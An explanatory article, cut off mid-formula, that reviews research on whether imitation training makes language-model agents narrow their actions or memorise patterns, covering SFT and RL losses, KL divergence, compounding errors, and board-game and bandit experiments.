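# Does imitation training make language-model agents memorise and narrow their actions?

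## What does it mean to train an agent on demonstrations, and what is the worry?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. The model writes a command, such as a search query or a click, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. Developers often teach models to do this by imitation. They record a stronger agent solving tasks, then train the model to reproduce the recordings. The method is simple and raises scores on the usual tests.

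Critics argue that imitation training makes agents repeat memorised patterns, settle on too few actions and fail when conditions change. Others blame demonstrations that are too few or too uniform, and maintain that imitation itself is sound. Most published experiments use open models with roughly 3 to 70 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

### A household task as a trajectory

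Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built a text simulator of household chores that much later work on agents uses. One of its tasks is to put a clean knife on a countertop. The appendix to *ReAct* (2022), a paper on letting a model write short reasoning notes between its actions, prints a complete successful run. Without the notes, it goes like this:

| Step | Action | Observation |
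| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | none | A list of the furniture and appliances in the room, and the task |
| 1–9 | Go to six cabinets and three drawers in turn | A bowl, a bottle and a mug; the other cabinets and all the drawers are closed |
| 10 | Go to countertop 1 | A lettuce, a mug, a pepper shaker and a spoon |
| 11 | Go to countertop 2 | A knife, among other things |
| 12 | Take the knife | The knife is in hand |
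| 13 | Go to the sink | A fork, a lettuce and a spatula |
| 14 | Clean the knife | The knife is clean |
| 15–16 | Go to countertop 1 and put the knife there | The knife is on the countertop |

A *trajectory* is the full record of observations and actions, in order. The *state* is the real condition of the room, including whatever is in the closed drawers, and an *observation* is the part of the state that the simulator reports. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses, and it gives each action a probability based on what the agent has seen so far. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) count the task, the observations and a description of the interface as what the agent has seen. The description gives the name, function and required format of each available action.

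A *rollout* is one attempt at a task, sampled from the model. Because the policy consists of probabilities, two rollouts of the same task can differ. *ReAct* prints a failed rollout of the knife task by a version of the agent that writes no notes. The agent found the knife at its second stop, tried to clean it without walking to the sink, and then repeated the same few commands until the run ended. The model's prompt contained examples, but the model was not fine-tuned, so agents can loop without imitation training.

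The word "action" can mean either a whole command or a single token. A command such as "take knife 1 from countertop 2" consists of several tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows a common convention that treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. How widely a model's output varies in tokens is different from how widely it varies in commands. For example, a model may alternate between two phrasings of a reasoning note and still issue the same command every time.

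### Copying the record

A *demonstration* is a trajectory, or one step of it, that an expert produced for the model to copy. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further, so that it gives a higher probability to the demonstrated outputs. *WebDancer* (2025), which describes the training of a web-search agent, uses a typical loss. In slightly simplified notation:

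$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,x_i \text{ not an observation}} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid c,\, x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is a token of the trajectory, $c$ is the task, $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before $x_i$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the sum. Training lowers $L$. A recorded token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, about 0.11 at 0.9, and about 4.6 at 0.01. The formula has no term for whether the task succeeded. It also gives no credit for other commands that would have worked as well, such as walking straight to countertop 2, so it is an obvious possible cause if policies turn out narrow.

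The sum covers the notes and commands that the model has to write but leaves out the observations. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a tool's outputs are not the model's own, so the model should not learn to predict them. *WebDancer* adds that leaving them out generally improves performance and robustness. The observations still serve as context for the next command, so the model practises responding to what the simulator returns, but this loss never directly trains it to predict the result of an action.

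This procedure is *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning in which the input is a situation and the correct answer is whatever the expert did there. It is much older than language models, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) traces it to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964 and by Chambers and Michie in 1969. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) trained a small neural network on simulated road images to choose a steering direction from camera and laser readings, and the network followed real roads under certain conditions.

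Fragility is an old complaint too. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, wrote that early clones of skilled human operators "were brittle and difficult to understand". *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes one way this fragility can arise. Errors cascade over a sequence of decisions and carry the learner into states that the expert never encountered and the demonstrations therefore do not cover.

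Early text agents learned from scripted experts or from people. Each of ALFWorld's 3,553 training tasks comes with an expert demonstration, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers* (2021). *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected over 1,600 human demonstrations in a simulated online shop. In October 2023, two papers used stronger language models as the experts. *FireAct* (2023) fine-tuned smaller models on successful runs by models such as GPT-4. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from 35,341 task instructions in six environments and kept 1,866 trajectories, nearly all by GPT-4. For five of the six environments, it accepted only trajectories with the maximum score.

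Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on these trajectories. On tasks from outside the six environments, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.65 after training on the filtered runs and 0.47 after training on unfiltered ones. Training on agent data alone also produced worse results on these outside tasks than mixing in general conversation, and they settled on one part agent data to four parts conversation. The 70-billion-parameter model matched GPT-3.5 on the outside tasks. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the training had brought out abilities the model already had, rather than making it overfit.

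Later datasets were larger. Agent-FLAN has 24,703 trajectories, according to *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025), and AgentBank has more than 50,000, according to *ATLaS* (2025). *Agent-FLAN* (2024), which introduced the first of these datasets, warned that most agent data mixes learning to follow a format with learning to reason. In 2026, Gu and colleagues described SFT on trajectories as a standard component of agent training.

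### Learning from a score

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) puts a score in the place of the record. The model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome (whether the answer is right, the code passes its tests or the knife is on the countertop), and training raises the probability of whatever earned more. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Yang and colleagues name with the older PPO as the two methods that dominate current practice. GRPO samples a group of rollouts of the same task and gives rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

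$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and the update makes every token of a successful rollout likelier and every token of a failed one less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing about the task. As Lambert sets out, GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and its standard form adds a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the model and its starting point.

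The rollouts in GRPO come from the model being trained, or from a very recent copy of it, so they are *on-policy* data. GPT-4's trajectories are *off-policy* data for a Llama model because a different model produced them. Many agents learn from both kinds of data, starting with SFT, because an untrained agent may succeed too rarely to earn any reward. A round of imitation teaches it the format and the basic choice of tools. In the recent recipes that Lambert summarises, general SFT comes before specialised SFT and extensive RL. In many systems, RL therefore starts from a policy that imitation has already shaped.

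### Narrowing, memorisation and failure

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" summarises the complaint that imitation training makes a model spread its probability over fewer actions, reuse patterns from its training, and perform worse when conditions change. These are separate claims, and any one can be true while the other two are false.

Researchers can measure the spread of a policy by its *action entropy*, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2 \pi(a)$, in bits. Four equally likely commands give 2 bits. If one command has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. *Action-space collapse* means that a policy concentrates on very few actions when several would work and the environment still permits the others.

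An agent that reads the list of furniture in each new kitchen and always searches the most likely place for a knife first would have zero entropy at every step. Yet its commands would change with the room, and it would find the knife in kitchens it had never visited without copying a recorded route. Narrow behaviour can also be harmless in Yao and colleagues' online shop, where any product that meets the request earns full marks, so an agent that always buys the first match loses no marks.

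*Memorisation* is the reuse of patterns from the training data where the new situation calls for something else. It doesn't always lower the agent's score. Suppose the instructions now tell the agent to write "grab", but the simulator still accepts the old command "take". An agent that keeps writing "take" is reusing its training but still succeeds, and it may vary its route through the kitchen as much as before. Gu and colleagues built a metric on this idea, Interface Reliance, which measures how strongly an agent prefers the names from its training to equivalent aliases.

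Agents can also fail without memorising their training data. When Gu and colleagues renamed the actions in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, scores fell substantially even for models that had not been trained on agent trajectories. Those models had no recorded runs to repeat, so it is more likely that the new names made the game harder. An agent can also fail without having a narrow policy. If it chooses almost evenly among its actions, it can wander around the kitchen until it runs out of steps.

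The three can also reinforce one another. Shridhar and colleagues noticed that a failed action in ALFWorld returns no useful information, so a fully deterministic agent tends to repeat the same wrong command. They had their agent generate alternative commands after a failure. In that situation, one outdated habit is enough to make an agent with a narrow policy fail the task. To show that one problem led to another in this way, an experimenter has to measure each step and put a comparison model without the imitation training through the same change.

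### What can change at test time

Test conditions are *in-distribution* when they resemble the training conditions and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they differ from them. The OOD label means little unless the writer also says how the conditions differ.

Changes to wording or names look the mildest. Goals in ALFWorld normally follow templates, but Shridhar and colleagues also tested goals that people had written in their own words. Their agent was a purpose-built text model that learned from an expert and then acted in a visual simulator. With template goals, it completed 19 percent of tasks in familiar rooms and 10 percent in unfamiliar ones. With human-written goals, it completed 8 percent and 3 percent. Gu and colleagues make an even smaller change by renaming the actions, with either synonyms or meaningless symbols, while keeping a description of each action in view.

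A new layout changes the room or the positions of its objects, but not the wording. ALFWorld has 140 test tasks in rooms from training, with the objects in new places, and 134 in rooms the agent has never seen. In the text version of the simulator, the best agents completed 40 percent of the tasks in familiar rooms and 35 percent in unseen ones. New layouts are not always harder, since on the cleaning tasks the agents completed 74 percent in unseen rooms and 67 percent in familiar ones.

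Failure on a harder task does not necessarily show memorisation. An agent trained to fetch one object may lack the skill to fetch two. New domains change nearly everything at once. For example, Zeng and colleagues trained agents on household chores, shopping, web navigation, a knowledge graph, an operating system and databases, then tested them on science experiments, a card game and four other unfamiliar tasks.

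Results on one kind of change do not carry over to another, as shopping agents illustrate. Yao and colleagues moved agents from their simulated shop to amazon.com and ebay.com and found similar performance, despite different products and search engines. This was possible because the simulator's page format is plain, so a simple translator can convert live pages into the format the agents were trained on. Gu and colleagues, using other models, kept the shop and its tasks and changed only the names of the actions, and the scores of the trajectory-trained Llama 2 agents collapsed.

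## Why might imitation narrow what a model does?

At some step in a run, an agent might have four commands to choose from: A, B, C and D. A and B would serve the task equally well, while C and D would waste a step. Before fine-tuning, the model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an entropy of 1.85 bits. The expert's demonstration uses A.

### Four commands and one label

A language model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For simplicity, treat each command as a single option with its own score. One training step on the SFT loss then changes the score of command $a$ by

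$$\eta\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[a = A] - \pi(a)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathbb{1}[a = A]$ is 1 for the demonstrated command and 0 for the others. With a step size of 1, the score of A rises by 0.6, and the scores of B, C and D fall by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Training | A (good) | B (good) | C | D | Entropy in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.85 |
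| One step on A | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1.56 |
| Endless steps on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Endless steps, half on A and half on B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a single step, B loses 39 percent of its probability and D loses 25 percent. The update lowers the score of each command that was not demonstrated in proportion to that command's current probability. The most probable alternative therefore falls fastest, even when it is as good as the demonstrated command.

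The same arithmetic applies to whole trajectories. Huang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* that raising the probability of the expert's trajectory lowers the combined probability of all the others, including those that would have succeeded. They conclude that entropy falls. Enough repetition of one trajectory does lower entropy, but a single step may not. If the demonstration had shown D, raising D's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and shrinking the rest in proportion would increase the entropy to 1.95 bits, and only further repetition would reduce it.

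Some loss of entropy comes from learning which commands are useless. When the labels alternate between A and B, the entropy falls from 1.85 bits to 1 as the policy stops using the two useless commands and keeps using both A and B.

### The case for the loss

The alternating labels also illustrate the main argument in imitation's defence. The KL divergence between a target distribution $p$ and a model's distribution $q$ is

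$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

and it is zero only when the two agree. As Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, the SFT loss equals the divergence $D(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The loss is therefore lowest for a policy that chooses each action as often as the data do. If an expert picks A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the ideal copy does the same, with the same entropy of 0.88 bits. A policy that always chose A would have an infinite loss, because it would give the demonstrations of B a probability of zero.

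Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a version of this for limited data. Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss estimates the expert's whole distribution over trajectories. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared Hellinger distance between the copy and the expert, another measure of how far apart two distributions lie, is at most

$$\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

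where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the learner could represent. The guarantee covers experts who choose at random, as long as the expert's policy is one that the learner could represent. With ample data, then, the copy should be about as varied as the expert.

Developers usually give each situation a single label, copy an expert that hardly varies, and train repeatedly on the same recordings. These practices are likelier causes of a narrow policy than the logarithmic loss, which does not by itself favour one.

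### Single labels, uniform experts and repeated training

A text agent chooses each command based on its whole history, and two recorded runs of the same task will rarely have the same history after ten steps. The dataset therefore contains only one continuation for almost every history. The expert might have chosen a different command on another day, but the data do not show it, and the lowest possible training loss comes from reproducing each recorded command with certainty. A neural network can soften this effect because it generalises across similar histories. If the recordings show command A in some kitchens and command B in very similar ones, the network can give both commands some probability until it has memorised which kitchen went with which command. More complete labels also seem to help. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), game-playing models trained on all optimal moves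 stayed closer to the highest entropy possible at their level of accuracy.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the loss of variety in general text. They fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on a set of instructions and answers, then compared several responses to the same prompt. On two writing tests, the overlap between responses rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on the instruction-following test, it rose from 12.7 to 44.5 on a scale of 100, while the quality score rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5. They attribute the loss of variety to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Command B could disappear because it is rare among the labels, or because fine-tuning lowers the probability of 0.3 that the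 original model gave it.

If an expert always chooses A, a policy that copies it perfectly will also always choose A, and so have zero entropy, however many demonstrations it is trained on. Many agent datasets rely on one or two teacher models, which may have strong habits. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages of training on different data. After SFT, the Think models had lost an average of 62 percent of the original model's diversity, and the Instruct models 38 percent. The paper suggests that the Think data were more uniform because two teachers had written the answers. However, this compares only two datasets, which may differ in other ways. Diversity also fell most on easier tasks with one dominant solution, where a narrower policy may do little harm.

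Repeated training makes the single labels matter more. In an early study, *Supervised fine-tuning of large language models on human demonstrations*, Ge, Hazarika and colleagues (2023) found that the entropy of the model's output fell throughout training, both when the model continued the recorded text and when it wrote freely. Perplexity on held-out examples rose, meaning that the model gave the reference text a lower probability. This is normally a sign of overfitting, but the quality of the generated text did not fall.

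Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, later found the same combination of high test perplexity and good test accuracy, which became more pronounced with longer training and large learning rates. Narrowing would explain both results. A model that is nearly certain of one good answer gives very low probability to another good answer, so its perplexity is high even though its own answer is fine.

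Narrowing does harm when a model gets several attempts at a task. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) sampled 100 solutions from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, for each problem in a school mathematics test. With longer SFT, the samples contained fewer distinct answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and the model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves, fell for large k as training continued. The model had become overconfident, so extra attempts tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

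These are experiments on text and mathematics, so they make narrow agent policies plausible without measuring an agent's choice of commands.

### Covering many actions or seeking one

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. *Forward KL*, $D(p \,\|\, \pi)$, puts the target first and averages over what the target does. *Reverse KL*, $D(\pi \,\|\, p)$, averages over what the policy does. Suppose the target gives A and B a probability of 0.49 each and C and D 0.01 each, and compare two imperfect policies:

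| Policy | A | B | C | D | Forward KL in bits | Reverse KL in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.84 |
| Narrow | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.27 | 0.90 |

Forward KL is lower for the even policy, although that policy wastes half its choices on C and D, while reverse KL is lower for the narrow policy, although that policy almost never chooses B. Researchers call forward KL *mode-covering* and reverse KL *mode-seeking*, where a mode is a cluster of likely outcomes.

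*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, notes that as the policy's probability for an outcome in the target approaches zero, the forward penalty for that outcome grows without limit, while the reverse penalty disappears. The paper overstates the consequence when it says that a policy can therefore collapse to a single mode under reverse KL "without penalty". The narrow policy still has a divergence of 0.90 bits because it chooses A almost twice as often as the target does.

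SFT minimises forward KL, as the decomposition of its loss showed. RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, according to a derivation in Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), *Retaining by Doing*. The policy maximises its expected reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$, and the best policy under that objective is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

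where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Theory would therefore expect imitation to keep many options open and RL to settle on one.

That expectation applies to policies that don't fully match their target, since forward and reverse KL are both zero when the match is exact. The target of RL also need not be narrow. If A and B earn 1, C and D earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.57 and B 0.43. This policy keeps the original model's 4-to-3 ratio between A and B and has an entropy of about 1.01 bits. Training that stops early or uses limited samples can still end far from it.

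Mode-covering also protects only the modes that appear in the data. Chen and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL in a simulation where one target bell curve represented old knowledge and another represented a new task. They trained with forward KL on samples from the new task only, and with reverse KL on the model's own samples. When the model was a single bell curve, learning the new task reduced its overlap with the old knowledge by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. This fits the naive expectation, described by Lambert, that SFT should forget less than RL because forward KL spreads probability widely. The result reversed when the model had two curves, one of which already matched the old knowledge. Forward KL pulled probability away from the old knowledge and reduced the overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the other curve to the new task and left the old one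 largely intact.

Chen and colleagues think the model with two curves is closer to a real language model. In their experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters, SFT did cause more forgetting than RL. Although forgetting other tasks differs from dropping alternatives within one task, the same reasoning applies to command B. If B never appears among the labels, forward KL does nothing to preserve the probability the original model gave it.

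The labels "forward" and "reverse" also depend on the choice of target. Huang, Yan and colleagues show that when rewards are 0 or 1, ordinary RL approximates a forward KL whose target is the model's own successful answers. RL can also narrow a policy. They prove that, under a technical condition, a model trained repeatedly on its own samples loses entropy on average through sampling noise alone, even if every sample earns the same reward.

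### How small errors compound

Imitation can also fail through cascading errors, a problem separate from narrowness. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of error at each step, a 50-step run has a $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39 percent, chance of at least one mistake. After a mistake, the agent may be in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, such as being at the sink with a fork when every recorded expert had brought the knife. The 1 percent error rate no longer applies there, because it came from situations the expert encountered.

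Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the run's length. Their bound is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $T$ is the number of steps, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1. With 50 steps and a 1 percent error rate, the extra cost could be as high as 25, whereas harmless, isolated mistakes would cost only 0.5 on average.

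The loss can grow with the square of the run's length because an agent that makes a mistake may also lose all the steps that follow. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), the first error falls on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and an agent that never recovers loses every step from there to the end. At a 1 percent error rate, such an agent loses an average of 10.9 steps in a 50-step run and 37.2 in a 100-step run, so doubling the length more than triples the loss. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in every environment.

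In many tasks, a mistake does less damage. An agent that opens the wrong cabinet, for example, loses one step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the expert could recover from any mistake at a cost of at most $u$, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the task's length, $T$. Here, however, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner reaches itself, and the paper's DAgger algorithm has the expert label those situations.

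The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues asked how small the error becomes after $n$ demonstrations, and for a deterministic expert they obtained

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $J$ is now expected reward and $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. The length of the run does not appear. The logarithmic loss adds up over all the steps of a recording, so it limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run. If that chance is 5 percent, the error rate per step is about 0.1 percent in a 50-step run and half that in a 100-step run.

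Some of the conditions for this result fit language-model agents. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure keeps $R$ fixed however long the run is, and the same network chooses every action. If the total reward grew with the length of the run, the bound would grow in proportion. Using a separate policy for each step would multiply the bound by the length again.

An expert that chooses at random can be harder to copy. In the worst case, the error shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. In this theory, the slower rate comes from differences in value among the expert's choices. If the expert varies only among equally good actions, the faster rate returns apart from a logarithmic factor, so this variety makes the expert only slightly harder to copy.

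The most doubtful condition is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues satisfied it in their experiments by giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, longer runs did not noticeably widen the gap between learner and expert. The gap did widen in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert. A small model that copies a much larger one may never match it, and the remaining error can again grow with the length of the run. The bounds also assume that the test environment is the one in which the expert was recorded, so they don't cover renamed commands or new layouts.

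An early web-agent experiment shows that better imitation does not always produce a better agent. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on successful runs by two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Large-2. The tasks came from WorkArena, a set of office chores such as filling in forms on a business website. They tried several learning rates and measured how often each trained model succeeded and how well it predicted the larger models' steps. On new versions of the training tasks, the learning rate that gave the worst predictions produced the best agent. On tasks absent from training, the models predicted steps about equally well, but one of them lost the ability to do the tasks at all.

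Caccia and colleagues then examined runs from that failing model. It performed best after 5,120 training samples. By 10,240 samples, it had stopped writing out its reasoning, and it began every attempt at one task, changing the current user, by clicking an element called "a324". The prompt contained that click as an example of the correct format, so the agent was repeating the example regardless of the page it was on. Imitation still helped with the best training set, in which every run included written reasoning, raising success by nearly 15 percent over the original model. Caccia and colleagues attribute the decline to training on situations that the experts reached and to the loss of reasoning abilities from pretraining, but their experiment does not separate the two causes.

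## Do imitation-trained agents use too few actions?

The web agent that began every attempt by clicking "a324" had clearly stopped using most of its actions. Other cases are harder to judge, because an agent that keeps repeating an action may have found the best one. Researchers therefore study agents in board games, slot machines and simulated houses, where they can count the agent's actions and often work out which ones were good.

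### Measuring variety

*Token entropy* is the entropy of the model's next token, averaged over the text it writes. It is easy to compute but a poor measure of how varied an agent's actions are. Suppose an agent writes each move as ten tokens, nine of them fixed formatting, and chooses evenly among four moves. Its token entropy is 0.2 bits, although its choice of move has an entropy of 2 bits. Varying the wording of its reasoning would raise token entropy even if the move never changed.

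*Action entropy* treats each whole command as one outcome. Researchers usually estimate it from samples because many different texts can end in the same command, but small samples can miss rare choices. For example, a policy that picks one move 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent has an action entropy of 0.47 bits. Eight samples from it will all be the same move in 43 percent of cases, giving an estimate of zero. Action entropy also counts a useless alternative as much as a good one.

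The entropy of an agent's actions within one situation differs from the entropy pooled over many situations. An agent that always looks for a knife in the most likely place has zero entropy within any one situation, but its pooled entropy is high because its actions vary between situations.

*Trajectory entropy* covers whole runs. In a game with fixed rules where each player looks only at the current board, it is the sum of the action entropies along the way:

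$$H(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\bigl[H(\pi_t(\cdot \mid s_t))\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy of whoever moves at step $t$, and the average is over the positions $s_t$ that arise. Because the sum includes both players, a completely predictable agent has high trajectory entropy against an erratic opponent. In tic-tac-toe, a random opponent's first reply alone adds 3 bits.

The *share of distinct trajectories* is the number of different runs divided by the number of all runs. It depends heavily on how many runs the researchers record. If an agent has ten equally likely ways to play, 20 games will show 8.8 of them on average, a share of 44 percent, while 200 games can show at most ten, a share of 5 percent. The measure also counts two runs as different whether they differ in one trivial step or in every step.

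### One optimal move or all of them

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, from July 2026, directly tests whether single labels narrow a policy. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants. One variant has 15 cells. Another uses the 12 corners of two joined cubes, and a player wins by taking all four corners of a rectangle. The third uses a 5-by-5 grid, and a player wins by taking four cells that form a square.

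The researchers generated board positions through random play and had a solver list the best moves in each. In the 5-by-5 game, the strongest solver searches only four moves ahead and then uses a rule of thumb, so its "optimal" moves are approximate. For each game, they built four training sets. Two sets show one optimal move per position and two show all of them. One set of each kind also includes written reasoning that goes through every legal move before the answer.

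All four sets cover the same positions and have the same number of rows. A position with three optimal moves has three rows in each set. The all-moves sets show a different move in each row, whereas the single-move sets repeat the first move on the solver's list. Because the single-move expert never varies, some collapse was to be expected, and the test is harsher than imitation in general. Training was also long, with 18 passes over the data, or 12 for the 5-by-5 game.

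The researchers compared the original model, the single-move version and the all-moves version, each with and without reasoning. They tested the models on 200 positions per game, half from training and half new, and sampled eight moves from each one for each position. They left out positions where every legal move was optimal.

Single-move training made the model more accurate, especially on positions from training, and sharply reduced its action entropy. When the model also reasoned, its entropy was close to zero, even in positions with several equally good moves. The all-moves model with reasoning was about as accurate on the trained positions, and its moves were substantially more varied in every game. On new positions, its accuracy was still competitive and its moves were still more varied. The all-moves model without reasoning was often less accurate, so the extra labels were not enough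 by themselves.

Reasoning narrowed play as well. The researchers compared answering directly with reasoning first in 24 cases, covering three versions of the model, four games and two groups of positions. Reasoning lowered entropy in 21 of them, and in the other three the model was almost deterministic either way. The largest drop was in the original model, which had not been trained on the games. Accuracy improved substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe, so better play cannot explain the whole effect. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the model starts with a slight preference for one move and that each written argument strengthens it until the model stops choosing the others.

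The pattern continued in complete games. Each model played 200 games against each of four programmed opponents, which ranged from a random player to the solver. Several models were predictable but played far below the solver's level, so they had not become narrow by converging on the best play.

### How much narrowing does accuracy require?

A model that learns to avoid bad moves has to lose some entropy. To separate this loss from the rest, the researchers calculated the highest entropy possible at a given accuracy. If a position has $n$ legal moves, of which $k$ are optimal, and the policy picks an optimal move with probability $p$, the ceiling is

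$$H^{\max}(p) = h_2(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

where $h_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of the split between optimal and other moves. A policy reaches the ceiling when it divides $p$ evenly among the optimal moves and the remainder evenly among the others.

With six legal moves, two of them optimal, and an accuracy of 0.8, the three terms are 0.72, 0.80 and 0.40, which add up to 1.92 bits. All the policies below have that same accuracy:

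| Policy | Two optimal moves | Four other moves | Entropy in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the ceiling | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.05 each | 1.92 |
| Both optimal moves, one mistake | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.20 on one | 1.52 |
| One optimal move, varied mistakes | 0.80, 0 | 0.05 each | 1.12 |
| One optimal move, one mistake | 0.80, 0 | 0.20 on one | 0.72 |

The second policy uses both optimal moves equally, so its 0.40-bit gap below the ceiling comes only from reduced variety among its mistakes. A gap therefore shows that a policy has narrowed more than its accuracy requires, but not necessarily that it has lost useful alternatives.

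The researchers also tested versions of each model saved during training, the earliest after one pass over the data. Entropy fell most steeply in the first few passes, while accuracy was still improving. The single-move models were often close to deterministic long before they became accurate. They stayed well below the ceiling, while the all-moves models remained closer to it throughout.

The small samples exaggerate the models' distance from the ceiling. In the example above, a policy exactly at the ceiling would score about 1.47 bits on average if the researchers estimated its entropy from eight samples without a correction. That bias could explain a gap of almost half a bit, but not the larger gap for models whose eight samples nearly always agree. It affects the single-move and all-moves models alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the exact distance from the ceiling.

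Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, did little to restore variety. When the models acted without reasoning, an increase from 0.3 to 0.8 raised the original model's diversity score by 0.727, but the single-move model's by only 0.088. A further increase to 1.3 added 0.481 and 0.059, respectively. Such small gains would be expected from a policy that has become nearly certain. If a model prefers one move to another by 10,000 to 1 at a temperature of 1, it still picks the preferred move more than 99.9 percent of the time at 1.3.

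These are tiny games with complete information, and the main experiments use one model, Qwen3-8B. Before training, it had lower diversity than the other two candidates, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. A model that started with more diversity could lose more of it.

### Exploring among slot machines

In the board games, a narrow policy can still be perfect if the move it has settled on is optimal. In a *multi-armed bandit*, settling on an arm too soon reduces the agent's reward. The name comes from a row of slot machines, or "arms", each with its own unknown average payout. An agent has a fixed number of pulls and tries to maximise its total payout. *Regret* is the expected payout it loses by not pulling the best arm every time. A greedy agent always pulls the arm with the best average so far, so it may abandon the best arm for good after one unlucky pull.

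The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule avoids this by giving a bonus to arms that the agent has rarely tried. At step $t$ it picks the arm with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(a)}}$$

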